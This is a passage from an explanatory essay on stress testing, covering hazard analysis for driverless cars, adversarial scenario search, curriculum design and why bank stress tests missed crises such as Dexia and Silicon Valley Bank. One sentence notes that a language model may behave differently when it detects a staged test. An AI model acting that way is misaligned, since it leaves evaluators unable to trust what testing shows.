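Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, recommends starting from real events. After an accident, people usually ask what would have prevented it, but they can also construct a *downward counterfactual*, a version of the event that turned out worse. This is especially useful for near misses, because people often treat a lucky escape as proof that their precautions worked.

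The San Antonio flood is a good case to work through. Nobody was hurt because the robotaxi was empty. An analyst can change one circumstance at a time:

- A passenger is in the back seat.
- The water presses against the doors, so the passenger can't open them.
- The storm has also cut the mobile network, so the passenger can't reach the company's staff.
- Several cars with the same software take the same road, and all of them make the same mistake.

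The first change only has the flood catch the car on a different trip, but the result could be a death instead of the loss of a vehicle. The later changes suggest specific tests, such as whether a passenger can get out without help and whether the company diverts its other cars when one gets into trouble.

Downward counterfactuals can also correct a misleadingly good record. Suppose that a robotaxi carries a passenger on half its trips, and that one in ten passengers would fail to escape from a car in deep water. Each time a car drives into a flood, the chance of a death is then

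0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

Twenty such incidents would lead to one death on average, but the chance of no deaths would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A company that saw no deaths might conclude that its cars handle floods safely when it had only been lucky.

The search can't find hazards that have no precursor in the record. Each added misfortune makes the scenario less probable. Analysts can limit this problem by stopping after a few changes and estimating the probability of each one separately.

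### Questioning each part of a system

Engineers also use methods that depend less on what happens to come to mind. Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team divides the design of a plant into sections and states what each one should do. It then applies a fixed list of *guide words*, such as "no", "more", "less" and "late", to each intended function to find possible deviations. For every deviation that makes sense, the team looks for causes, consequences and safeguards.

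The same questions work for software. Here they are for a driverless car's estimate of the depth of water ahead:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The car gets no estimate | It treats the road as dry |
| More | The estimate is too high | It stops on a fast road because of a puddle |
| Less | The estimate is too low | It drives into deep water |
| Late | The estimate arrives too late | It can't brake in time |
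| Other than | The sensor measures a reflection | It misjudges where the road surface is |

Applying seven guide words to 40 such signals gives 280 questions, which a team can work through in a series of meetings. The fixed list makes it harder to skip a dull hazard in favor of a dramatic one. But a team that considers one deviation at a time can miss accidents that require several, and it must still imagine what each deviation would mean in practice.

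*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) deals more directly with accidents in which no part breaks. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for complex systems that rely heavily on software. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each process, with instructions going down and feedback coming up. In the robotaxi example, the diagram would include the driving software, the company's remote staff and the people who update the maps.

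For each instruction, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. Take the instruction to stop for water:

1. The software doesn't give it, and the car enters the flood.
2. The software gives it when stopping is dangerous, for instance with a van close behind.
3. The software gives it too late.
4. The software cancels it too soon, and the car sets off again while the road is still flooded.

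Finally, the analysts look for reasons each of these might happen. The software might underestimate the water's depth, or the staff might know about the flood but have no quick way to close the road on the map. In San Antonio, the car detected the water and still drove into it, so an analysis that looked only for broken sensors could have missed the problem.

Comparisons of these methods have produced mixed results. Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues (2014) applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft and found causes of hazards that a fault-tree analysis had left out, though Leveson had invented STPA. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied both STPA and *failure mode and effects analysis*, an older method for identifying how each component could fail, to the same collision-avoidance system for cars. The two methods gave similar results overall.

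Nobody has a complete list of the hazards in a real system, so such comparisons can show that one method found hazards another missed, but not how many both missed. Each study also covers only one system and a few analysts, which makes it hard to separate the quality of the method from the skill of the people using it.

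## When is a far-fetched scenario useful, and when is it a waste?

A team that looks thoroughly for hazards will find more scenarios than it can simulate, so it has to decide how extreme a scenario can be and still be worth simulating. A system can pass mild scenarios without showing how it would cope with a disaster. But if the scenarios are too extreme, engineers can waste weeks on a crash that no driver could have avoided. A self-driving car trained on hopeless situations may also learn needless caution, such as crawling past every parked van.

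Banks face the same choice, and finance researchers have worked out a mathematical answer.

### Measuring how far-fetched a scenario is

*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) describes two problems with hand-picked scenarios. Risk managers who rely on history overlook plausible dangers that haven't happened yet. Those who imagine something very unlikely may get an alarming result and not know whether to act on it. The paper proposes instead that the manager set a limit on how implausible a scenario may be and use a program to find the one within that limit that causes the largest loss.

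The search needs a *plausibility measure*, a number that says how far a scenario departs from what past data or a model would lead one to expect. They use the Mahalanobis distance, as Koren and colleagues did for pedestrians. It counts standard deviations from the average, and for several quantities it also takes account of how they usually move together. If a and b each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r, then

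distance² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

Let a be a fall in house prices and b a rise in unemployment. The two tend to get worse together, with a correlation of 0.6. A bank's loss is 2a + b. Its risk manager picks a scenario in which house prices crash (a = 3) and unemployment improves slightly (b = −1). The squared distance is (9 + 3.6 + 1) / 0.64 = 21.25, so the distance is 4.6. The loss is 5.

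To find the worst case within distance 3, the program first works out the most damaging direction. It combines the two loss weights, 2 and 1, using the correlation:

a: 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6

b: 0.6 × 2 + 1 = 2.2.

The point (2.6, 2.2) is at distance 2.72. Multiplying both coordinates by 3/2.72 moves it to the limit, at about (2.9, 2.4), where the loss is 8.2.

| Scenario | a | b | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
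| Hand-picked | 3 | −1 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| House prices fall, unemployment stays average | 3 | 0 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| House prices fall, unemployment rises as expected | 3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| Worst case within distance 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 8.2 |

The hand-picked scenario is both less plausible and less harmful than the worst case. If the two factors follow a bell curve, the hand-picked scenario's probability density is about 460 times lower than the worst case's.

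The middle rows show a common mistake, which is to change one factor and leave the rest at their average or latest values. Breuer and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and similar distributions, the scenario is most plausible when the other factors take their expected values given the change. In this example, using those values also makes the scenario more harmful.

They tried the search on a simulated portfolio of 100 Swiss franc loans to borrowers in Europe, worth €1 million in total. The bank expected a profit of about €16,000. In a hand-picked scenario where the economy shrank by 3%, the expected profit was still €15,950. An equally plausible scenario produced an expected loss of €98,101, enough to use up all the capital that regulators required for such loans. The danger came from the exchange rate, which the recession scenario hardly tested. For similar borrowers with loans in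 euros, the recession was a reasonable choice, because it cut the expected profit to €14,249 and the worst case cut it only a little further, to €13,291.

The results also show that a mild test can lead a manager to prepare for the wrong currency movement. For franc loans to safer borrowers, the worst case within distance 4 was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the value of the bank's margin and left a profit of €13,859. Within distance 6, the worst case was a much stronger franc. Borrowers then owed far more in euros, many defaulted, and the bank lost €135,203.

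If a manager limits the search to the region that contains 95% of the probability, the maximum loss depends on how many risk factors the model includes. Breuer and colleagues describe two managers who do this for the same bonds, one with 150 risk factors and the other with 310. The second reports a maximum loss 1.4 times as high, only because the model is more detailed. Limiting the search to a fixed distance avoids this problem but is harder to interpret. With two factors that follow a bell curve, about 99% of outcomes lie within distance 3, but with 150 factors an ordinary outcome lies at a distance of about 12.

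### When the past is a poor guide

The distance depends on averages, spreads and correlations estimated from past data, which may change in a crisis. If house prices and unemployment were no longer correlated, the hand-picked scenario would lie at distance 3.2 and the supposed worst case at 3.8. This would reverse their ranking, making the hand-picked scenario the more plausible one, and a more thorough search using the old correlation would never reveal the change.

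A manager who had dismissed the paper's worst-case rate for the Swiss franc as too far-fetched would have regretted it. In the worst case within distance 6, a euro bought 1.19 francs, 5.7 standard deviations below the model's average. By August 2011, less than two years after the paper appeared, a euro bought even fewer. This is not a strict test of the model, which looked only one year ahead.

Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, offer a partial remedy. They search over whole probability distributions instead of single outcomes, so the correlations themselves can change. Their measure of how far an alternative distribution q lies from the original distribution p is the *relative entropy*, which for a list of possible outcomes is

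sum of q × log(q / p).

In the housing example, if the factors follow bell curves, moving both averages to the worst case at distance 3 gives a relative entropy of 4.5. Removing the correlation gives only 0.34. A search wide enough to include the first change would therefore also include a world without the correlation.

This is an improvement, but the search still starts from a model. If that model gives an event zero probability, any distribution that includes the event is infinitely far from the model, so the search never reaches the event.

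### Starting from the failure

Setting a limit in advance is hard when nobody knows how extreme a scenario should be. A *reverse stress test* avoids this by starting from a stated failure and working back to the events that could cause it. If the bank in the housing example would fail at a loss of 10, the closest scenario that causes this loss is about (3.5, 3.0), at a distance of 3.7. The managers can then discuss whether that is close enough to worry about.

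Engineers can ask the same kind of question about a driverless car. They might start with an outcome, such as the car floating in water with a passenger inside, and look for the most ordinary series of events that leads to it. Adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely path to a failure, is a reverse stress test in this sense.

A reverse stress test can also produce a distribution. In *Stress Testing with f-divergences*, Makam, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2026) look for the distribution that meets given constraints while departing least from a model. For example, suppose a model gives a 90% chance of no loss, a 9% chance of losing 10 and a 1% chance of losing 100, for an average loss of 1.9. The smallest change that raises the average to 10, measured by relative entropy, makes those probabilities about 81%, 10% and 9%. The loss of 10 becomes only slightly more likely, but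 the loss of 100 becomes nine times as likely, so an analyst should ask what could make such a large loss that frequent.

Working backwards is much harder for a whole banking system over several years, because shocks interact and banks react to them. In *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) avoid this difficulty by running a model forwards thousands of times.

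1. A program draws a random combination of economic shocks, using sizes and correlations estimated from past data. It also varies the model's own parameters, since nobody knows them exactly.
2. The model calculates what happens to the euro area's economies and about 90 banks. Banks in trouble lend less, which can deepen a recession.
3. The researchers pick out the 10% of scenarios with the worst outcome after three years.
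4. They look at what these scenarios have in common.

The worst scenarios depended on what the researchers wanted to protect. All the sets they selected involved a recession, but falling asset prices mattered more for the banks' solvency, and real interest rates mattered more for lending. Unlike a single scenario, the method also gives probabilities. The chance that the banking system's capital ratio would fall 1.5 percentage points below the regulatory thresholds was under 1% within one year and about 5% within five. Aikman and colleagues also found that a single official scenario from 2023 tested most large banks hard enough but some smaller ones only mildly.

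Repeated simulation can miss scenarios, although the paper claims it ensures that none are missed. The model can produce only the kinds of shock it includes, and a limited number of runs will miss some of those. A crisis with a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in each scenario has a 61% chance of not appearing in any of 5,000 scenarios. Selecting the worst 10% also captures fairly ordinary bad times rather than rare disasters.

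### Crashes that no driver could avoid

In finance, a large loss is bad whatever caused it, but a simulated car crash is useful mainly if the car could have prevented it or made it less severe. A search that looks only for crashes doesn't check whether the car could have done either.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians. They counted a failure when a car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. Ordinary adaptive stress testing returned 25 failures. In all of them, the first car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then moved too close to it, which engineers can't fix by changing the car.

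They then changed the search's score to reward failures whose paths differed from those already found.

| Kind of failure | Ordinary score | Score that rewards variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

The new score had no rule about blame, but it discouraged repetition, and the search then found faults in the driving program as well. Pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures.

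In a separate experiment, Corso and colleagues added a rule about blame based on *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of driving rules that defines safe distances and the proper response when a gap becomes too small. A collision counted only if the car had broken the rules for more than a certain share of the time. The car was blameless in most of the crashes under the ordinary score, but every crash under the new one involved some improper driving. In one, sensor errors caused the car to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping.

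Such rules depend on what we expect of a driver. The safe following distance depends on the follower's reaction time, which Corso and colleagues set to zero because their simulated car reacted instantly. For a car travelling at 28 mph behind one at 25 mph, their formula then gives a safe gap of about 2.4 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it gives about 17 metres, so the assumed reaction time determines whether a 10-metre gap counts as safe or dangerous.

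Another way to assign blame is to replay the crash with a different driver. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the attacking vehicle repeats its movements exactly, but a model of a careful and competent human driver replaces the system under test. The driver model comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. If the careful driver avoids the collision, the system was at fault. Xiao and colleagues applied this check to collisions from three existing kinds of scenario generator and from their own, CARS.

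| Generator | Collisions a careful driver would have avoided | Time steps with physically infeasible movement |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

Out of 1,000 collisions each method generates, about 73 from STRIVE and 887 from CARS would point to a fault in the car. Much of the difference is probably because CARS trains the attacker to approach steadily and stay close, which gives a careful driver time to react.

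The choice of careful driver changes the result somewhat. Under two other standards, 79.7% and 97.1% of CARS's collisions were avoidable, and 73.8% were avoidable under all three. At roundabouts, the main model's figure fell to 57.5%. One likely reason is that this driver can brake but not steer, so some crashes it couldn't prevent might have been easy to steer around.

A rougher check needs no second simulation. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, call a collision avoidable if, at any moment they sampled in the last two seconds, the car had either 5 metres of free space to one side or enough distance ahead to stop. They calculate the stopping distance in metres from the speed v in metres per second:

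v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5.

At 30 mph, the formula gives about 15 metres. It leaves no time for the car to detect the danger, so it probably counts some unavoidable crashes as avoidable. About 91% of the scenarios from Ghazal and colleagues' generator, which uses two language models, ended in a collision. About 60% of those collisions passed the check when the car used the simulator's built-in driving program. The share was 40% with one speed setting and 80% with the other, so even this favourable figure depends heavily on the set-up. Ghazal and colleagues themselves call the check weak evidence that a scenario reveals a correctable fault.

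Testers shouldn't discard every scenario with an unavoidable crash, though, because the car can still brake. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h before impact removes 64% of the car's kinetic energy, which could decide whether a pedestrian survives. For such scenarios, testers should measure the speed at impact instead of counting collisions.

### Problems worth training on

Scenarios with unavoidable crashes do more harm in training than in testing. If the system receives the same large penalty whether the car brakes, steers or does nothing, it learns nothing about how to respond. It can reduce the penalty only by avoiding such situations, for example by driving very slowly everywhere.

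In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) aim for scenarios that are as hard as possible for the current driving system but that at least one possible driver could get through safely. Nobody can test every possible driver, so they use a rule-based expert driver as a guide and train the scenario generator to prefer dangerous scenarios that can be resolved. A better driver may still be able to handle a scenario that defeats the expert, so this approach could exclude some useful scenarios. *SaFeR* (2026) uses a learned estimate of which situations a car can still escape from.

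An earlier method doesn't need an expert in advance. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a program to solve mazes that another program built. If the builder is rewarded only for making the learner score badly, it can wall off the goal, so they added a rival to the learner, a second maze-solver on the builder's side.

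1. The builder places the walls, the goal and the starting point.
2. The learner and the rival both try the maze.
3. The program subtracts the learner's score from the rival's. The difference estimates the learner's *regret*, the gap between what it achieved and what was achievable.
4. The builder and the rival train to increase this difference, while the learner trains to reduce it.

Some invented scores show why this works:

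| Maze | Rival's score | Learner's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A builder that minimises the learner's score picks a walled-off goal, while one that maximises regret picks a winding corridor, which is hard but possible. As the learner masters such corridors, the builder has to find harder ones.

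The researchers then tested the learners on mazes that people had designed. In one, called Labyrinth, learners trained with regret reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those whose builder had only tried to lower their score and none for those trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, the learners trained with regret succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in 0%. Even the best learners failed most of the time, and each figure comes from only five training runs. Still, a builder that sets solvable problems clearly worked better here than one that sets impossible ones.

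Later work found two weaknesses. The first is that true regret requires knowing the best possible score, which is rarely available, so researchers use estimates. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that two widely used estimates tended to follow how often the learner already succeeded. Much of the training therefore went on problems it had mastered. They propose choosing problems by *learnability*,

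p × (1 − p),

where p is the learner's success rate. This is highest, at 0.25, for a problem the learner solves half the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. The method did better than the regret estimates in four test environments, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the measure.

Learnability has a drawback for rare disasters because it gives no weight to a problem that the learner has never solved. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) similarly sets the score of any such problem to zero. This removes impossible problems, but it can also remove the hardest solvable ones. For example, a learner that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of its first ten attempts.

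The second weakness affects even a perfect measure of regret. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024), a program has to pull the correct one of 64 levers, but it can only sometimes see which one is correct. The right lever earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, but both amounts are ten times larger when the answer is hidden. Someone who knew the hidden answer would earn 10 points, while guessing loses 9.7 on average, so the regret is 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2. The method therefore trained the program almost entirely on hidden answers, where there is nothing to learn. Afterwards, the program failed even when it could see the answer.

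A driverless car faces a similar problem at a blind corner. If a child runs out from behind a wall, a driver who knew the child was there would have stopped in time, but neither the car nor a careful human could have known. Beukman and colleagues train on such cases first, then move on to situations the learner can tell apart from them. They acknowledge that this problem hasn't mattered much in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the regret estimates were inaccurate.

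### Why an impossible test can still find a real fault

Filtering out implausible scenarios and unavoidable crashes saves effort, but these filters are based on the scenario rather than the fault engineers need to fix. A fault that appears in an absurd scenario may also cause trouble under ordinary conditions.

The second car in the crossing experiment is a good example. The search had to arrange the pedestrians' movements and the sensor errors to reveal that the car followed too closely, and that exact combination may never occur on a real street. But following too closely is dangerous whenever the car ahead brakes hard, for whatever reason.

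In the earlier example, a car meets a flooded road with broken traffic lights and a police officer waving cars onto the wrong side once every 400 million miles. On its own, that scenario deserves little attention. But suppose the car fails there because it can't understand the officer's hand signals. If it meets someone directing traffic by hand once every 10,000 miles, the same fault can affect it 40,000 times as often as the flooded-road scenario occurs.

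To find out whether a strange failure matters, engineers can make the scenario more ordinary in small steps and see when the failure disappears. In a bell-curve model, halving every disturbance moves a scenario from 6 standard deviations from the mean to 3, where the probability density is about 730,000 times higher. A failure that still occurs after this change deserves much more attention than one that disappears at the first small step.

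Testers should also check that a crash wasn't caused by bad physics in the simulator. A language model may also behave differently if it detects that a test is staged.

Engineers could try this with Waymo's simulated elephant, replacing it with a horse, then a cow, then a sofa that has fallen off a lorry. If the car handles everything except the elephant, they can probably leave the problem for later in San Francisco, where the car is unlikely to meet one. If it also hits the sofa, the elephant test has exposed a fault that they need to fix.

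## Did bank stress tests foresee the crises that followed?

Banking has the longest record of formal stress tests that can be compared with later events. Supervisors published detailed scenarios and results, and some crises followed within months. In most cases, the tests had given little warning.

Bank stress tests failed to foresee crises for different reasons. Some scenarios were too mild, and others tested a different kind of shock from the one that occurred. In other cases, the model that calculated the scenario's effects was faulty, for example because it left out an important effect. A harsher scenario corrects only the first of these problems.

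### From a scenario to a capital ratio

A bank's *capital* is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. Losses reduce it, and a bank that has none left can't repay everybody. Supervisors compare capital with *risk-weighted assets*, the total of the bank's loans and investments, with safer ones counting for less:

capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets.

The supervisor first writes the scenario as a set of numbers. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Stress Test Scenarios* (2023), for example, gives quarterly values for 28 variables over about three years. In its imagined recession, US unemployment peaks at 10% and house prices fall by 38%. Models then estimate how much each bank would earn in those conditions and lose on loans and trading. Profits add to capital and losses reduce it. Risk-weighted assets may also grow, because loans count for more as they become riskier.

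Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender to households and public bodies, reported its results in *Résultat du stress test 2011 à l’échelon de l’Union européenne* (2011). In the adverse scenario, it would earn €1.4 billion over two years before loan losses, and lose €3.1 billion on loans and other assets.

| | End of 2010 | End of 2012, adverse scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | €17.0 billion | €15.2 billion |
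| Risk-weighted assets | €140.8 billion | €146.4 billion |
| Capital ratio | 12.1% | 10.4% |

The pass mark was 5%, so Dexia had €7.9 billion to spare and announced that it needed no new capital. Less than 12 weeks later, it was close to collapse.

### Scenarios milder than the crisis

Before the 2008 crisis, many countries tested their banks under a programme run by the International Monetary Fund. *Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) looked at countries that had published results between 2005 and mid-2007. The overwhelming majority had concluded that their banks were robust, even in very severe scenarios. Some of those countries did escape a full banking crisis, but others did not.

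Alfaro and Drehmann checked whether past data could have produced harsh enough scenarios by running their own simple tests on 43 banking crises in 30 countries since 1974.

1. For each crisis, they built a model that predicts economic growth from its own past, using only data from before the crisis.
2. They found the model's worst past error, the largest amount by which growth had fallen short of the prediction, and used it as the stress scenario.
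3. They applied this shock one year before the crisis began and compared the resulting drop in growth with the real one.

| Crises | Number | Share in which the real drop was worse than the test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| 2007 and 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| After three years of growth above 2% a year | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of growth below 2% a year | 14 | 36% |

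These tests measured the fall in economic output rather than the banks' losses, and they were not the supervisors' own. Still, they show that the worst past shock can be a poor guide. A tester who relies on recent data will underestimate the next disaster, as people on flood plains did when they took the last big flood as the limit. The tests did worst after years of strong growth, when people most readily believe a reassuring result.

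Older data helps only partly. Alfaro and Drehmann cite Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who found that the British downturn was not unusual compared with records of economic output going back to 1857. But the economy of 1857 was so different that its data may be of little use for testing a modern bank.

Requiring scenarios to be plausible can also exclude the one that later happens. Before August 2007, the rate banks charged each other for three-month loans was usually 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points above a nearly risk-free rate. During the crisis the gap rose above 3 points, at least 20 times its usual level. Alfaro and Drehmann say that a scenario with such a gap would certainly have failed a plausibility check before the crisis.

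European supervisors chose a mild scenario even after that crisis. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors' *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) describes an adverse scenario in which the EU economy doesn't grow in 2010 and shrinks by 0.4% in 2011. The actual contraction in 2009 was 4.2%. The scenario was still three percentage points worse than the forecast over two years, and banks entered it after heavy losses. Seven of the 91 banks failed the test.

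Ireland's two largest banks passed the EU stress test, Bank of Ireland with €933 million to spare and Allied Irish Banks (AIB) with €352 million, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. AIB's result assumed that it would raise €7.4 billion, more than 20 times that margin, The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* reported. Four months later, the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank’s stress test* (2010) reported that both banks were waiting for bailouts.

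Both banks might have failed the test if it had assumed a harsher recession. The test also didn't directly examine *liquidity*, a bank's ability to pay out cash when depositors and lenders want their money back. The Irish regulator had already found AIB's weakness in a stricter test earlier that year, which produced the €7.4 billion figure.

### A model fitted to old mortgages

By June 2008, the US companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion in home loans. From 2002 their regulator, OFHEO, required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad housing and interest-rate conditions. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company meeting this standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government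 took control of them, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the part of the test that dealt with 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. The scenario was too mild. House prices fell 11% from peak to trough in the test and 18% in reality. In the test they even rose for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default.

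To measure the model's error separately, Frame and colleagues ran the model with the true path of house prices and interest rates. Defaults during the crisis were still four to five times what it predicted. The two-year default rate reached about 2.5% in 2008, compared with the model's prediction of around 0.5%.

OFHEO had fitted the model to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In data from before 2000, someone who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Refitting the model every quarter would have roughly halved its errors after 2006, and adding data such as borrowers' credit scores would have reduced them further.

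| Version of the test | When it would have shown too little capital |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's model | Not before the companies failed |
| Updated model with more facts about borrowers | About a year before they failed |
| The same model with the true fall in house prices | End of 2006, almost two years before |

The last row relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. The middle row is more useful, because the regulator could have updated its model with data available at the time. Frame and colleagues also point out that a mild scenario isn't always a mistake. A test harsh enough to rule out any failure might require so much capital that its costs would exceed its benefits.

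The regulator had a practical reason for not updating the model. The law required it to disclose the test in full, and it had published every scenario and parameter in the government's official journal, which made changes cumbersome. Disclosure let outsiders check the model but also helped keep it in use after it was outdated.

The test also covered only mortgages the companies already held or guaranteed. Loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage, so even a good test in 2006 would have missed them.

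### Scenarios of the wrong kind

The EU used a harsher recession in its 2011 test, but the scenario remained in line with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting on its debts, according to the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011). The authority could hardly have published a default scenario without casting doubt on that commitment. In March 2012, within the two years the test covered, Greece imposed losses of more than half the face value on private holders of its bonds.

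Dexia was vulnerable to a government debt crisis because it lent so much to public bodies. Yet in its test results, the fall in government bond prices cost its trading business only €4 million. Dexia also set aside €765 million for possible losses on other government debt, a small sum compared with its €15.2 billion of capital. The scenario made borrowing more expensive for banks, but it didn't simulate lenders refusing to lend. The authority did warn in its report that a worsening debt crisis could make funding more expensive and harder to get.

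Dexia's high capital ratio also depended on risk-weighting, which counted its assets at well below their full value. Its €17.0 billion of capital was only 3.1% of its €548 billion of unweighted assets, so a loss of about 3% on those assets would have wiped out its capital.

After Dexia's near-collapse, the authority's chairman, Andrea Enria, admitted that the test had not reassured markets, "especially due to the treatment of sovereign exposures", as City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reported. The European Commission argued that Dexia's pass didn't discredit the test because conditions in the government debt markets had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This is a weak defence, because a stress test is meant to show what happens if conditions get worse.

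Silicon Valley Bank is an even clearer example of the wrong kind of scenario. Its customers were mostly technology companies, and it had put much of their money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. Rates rose sharply in 2022. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about 20% of its value when new bonds pay 4%, because nobody will pay full price for the lower income. In March 2023 the bank announced a loss on bonds it had sold, its customers rushed to withdraw their money, and California's regulator closed it.

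Silicon Valley Bank was not among the 23 banks in the Federal Reserve's 2023 stress test. In its review of the bank's failure, the Federal Reserve found that supervisory stress tests would have applied to the bank earlier if the rules hadn't changed in 2018 and 2019.

But including Silicon Valley Bank would probably not have exposed the problem. In the test's recession, short-term interest rates fell to near zero and ten-year rates fell by more than 3 percentage points. The bond in the example would then rise back above its original price. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2023) confirms that falling rates raised the value of banks' securities. This was the main reason the banks' average capital ratio fell by less than in the previous year's test, even though the unemployment and house-price assumptions were worse. A harsher scenario of the same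 kind, with an even bigger fall in long-term rates, would have made Silicon Valley Bank's bonds look even safer.

The Federal Reserve added a separate shock with higher inflation that year, but applied it only to the largest banks, mainly to their trading positions, and the results didn't affect their capital requirements. Even a full scenario with rising rates might not have revealed the danger, because the rules let banks in Silicon Valley Bank's class leave unrealised losses on bonds out of their capital ratios.

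No capital test would have simulated the run on Silicon Valley Bank. According to the Federal Reserve's review, customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Among banks that failed in 2008, Wachovia lost an estimated $10 billion or so in deposits over eight days, and Washington Mutual lost about $19 billion over 16 days. Silicon Valley Bank lost deposits more than 30 times as fast as either.

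The bank's own tests had found part of the weakness. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its internal liquidity tests, which simulate customers withdrawing their money. Managers began arranging more funding but moved too slowly, and they switched to less cautious assumptions that hid some of the risk. A few months earlier, when the bank breached a limit on interest-rate risk, they had changed their model's assumption about how long deposits would stay. A better scenario wouldn't have helped much, because managers were willing to change the tests' assumptions instead of reducing the bank's risk.

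### What a test can do without predicting

Defenders of stress tests reply that a test can be useful without predicting a crisis. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012), Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis accept that the tests are poor at giving early warning in calm times, but argue that well-designed ones can be quite effective in managing a crisis already under way.

The best example is the US test of early 2009, which covered the 19 largest banking groups. Investors didn't know which banks were sound, so the Federal Reserve published results for each one. As Dent and colleagues describe, banks that needed more capital had six months to raise it, and the Treasury promised to provide it if private investors would not. Almost all of these banks raised the money privately. Many observers credit the test with restoring confidence, though the Treasury's promise was an important part of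 that because it made bad results less alarming.

A test can also make banks safer by prompting them to raise capital before they get their results. The 2011 test missed Dexia's problems, but European banks raised about €50 billion of capital, after repayments to governments, in the first four months of that year, partly to prepare for it. Eight banks failed the test, and 20 would have failed without the new capital.

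US banks had common equity worth about 4.8% of their total assets at the end of 2006 and 8.9% at the end of 2024. Stress tests contributed to that rise, but so did stricter capital rules introduced after the crisis, and their effects are hard to separate.

Extra capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so it helps even when the stress test used the wrong scenario. A bank that holds more capital in case of a property crash is also better prepared for a pandemic. Fixes to automated systems are often more specific. Training a self-driving car to recognise deep water does little to improve how it drives on ice, although a general precaution, such as slowing down when its sensors disagree, could help with both.

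The pandemic partly tested this argument. US unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020, well above the 10% peak in that year's official scenario, but no large US bank failed. Large banks' average capital ratio even rose during the year, from about 12% to about 13%. However, the government sent money to households and businesses, which kept many borrowers from defaulting, and the Federal Reserve supported markets and restricted payouts to banks' shareholders. The banks entered the pandemic with much more capital than they had in 2007, but they never faced the losses that such high unemployment would normally cause.

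### Asking banks what would break them

A reverse stress test starts from a failure and looks for its causes, which lets each bank search for its own weak points. *Exploring vulnerabilities through reverse stress testing* (Adams-Kane, 2024) describes one that New Zealand's central bank ran in 2024. The central bank set the level to which capital should fall and asked each bank for a plausible scenario that would cause the fall. The banks modelled their scenarios and adjusted the severity until capital fell close to that level.

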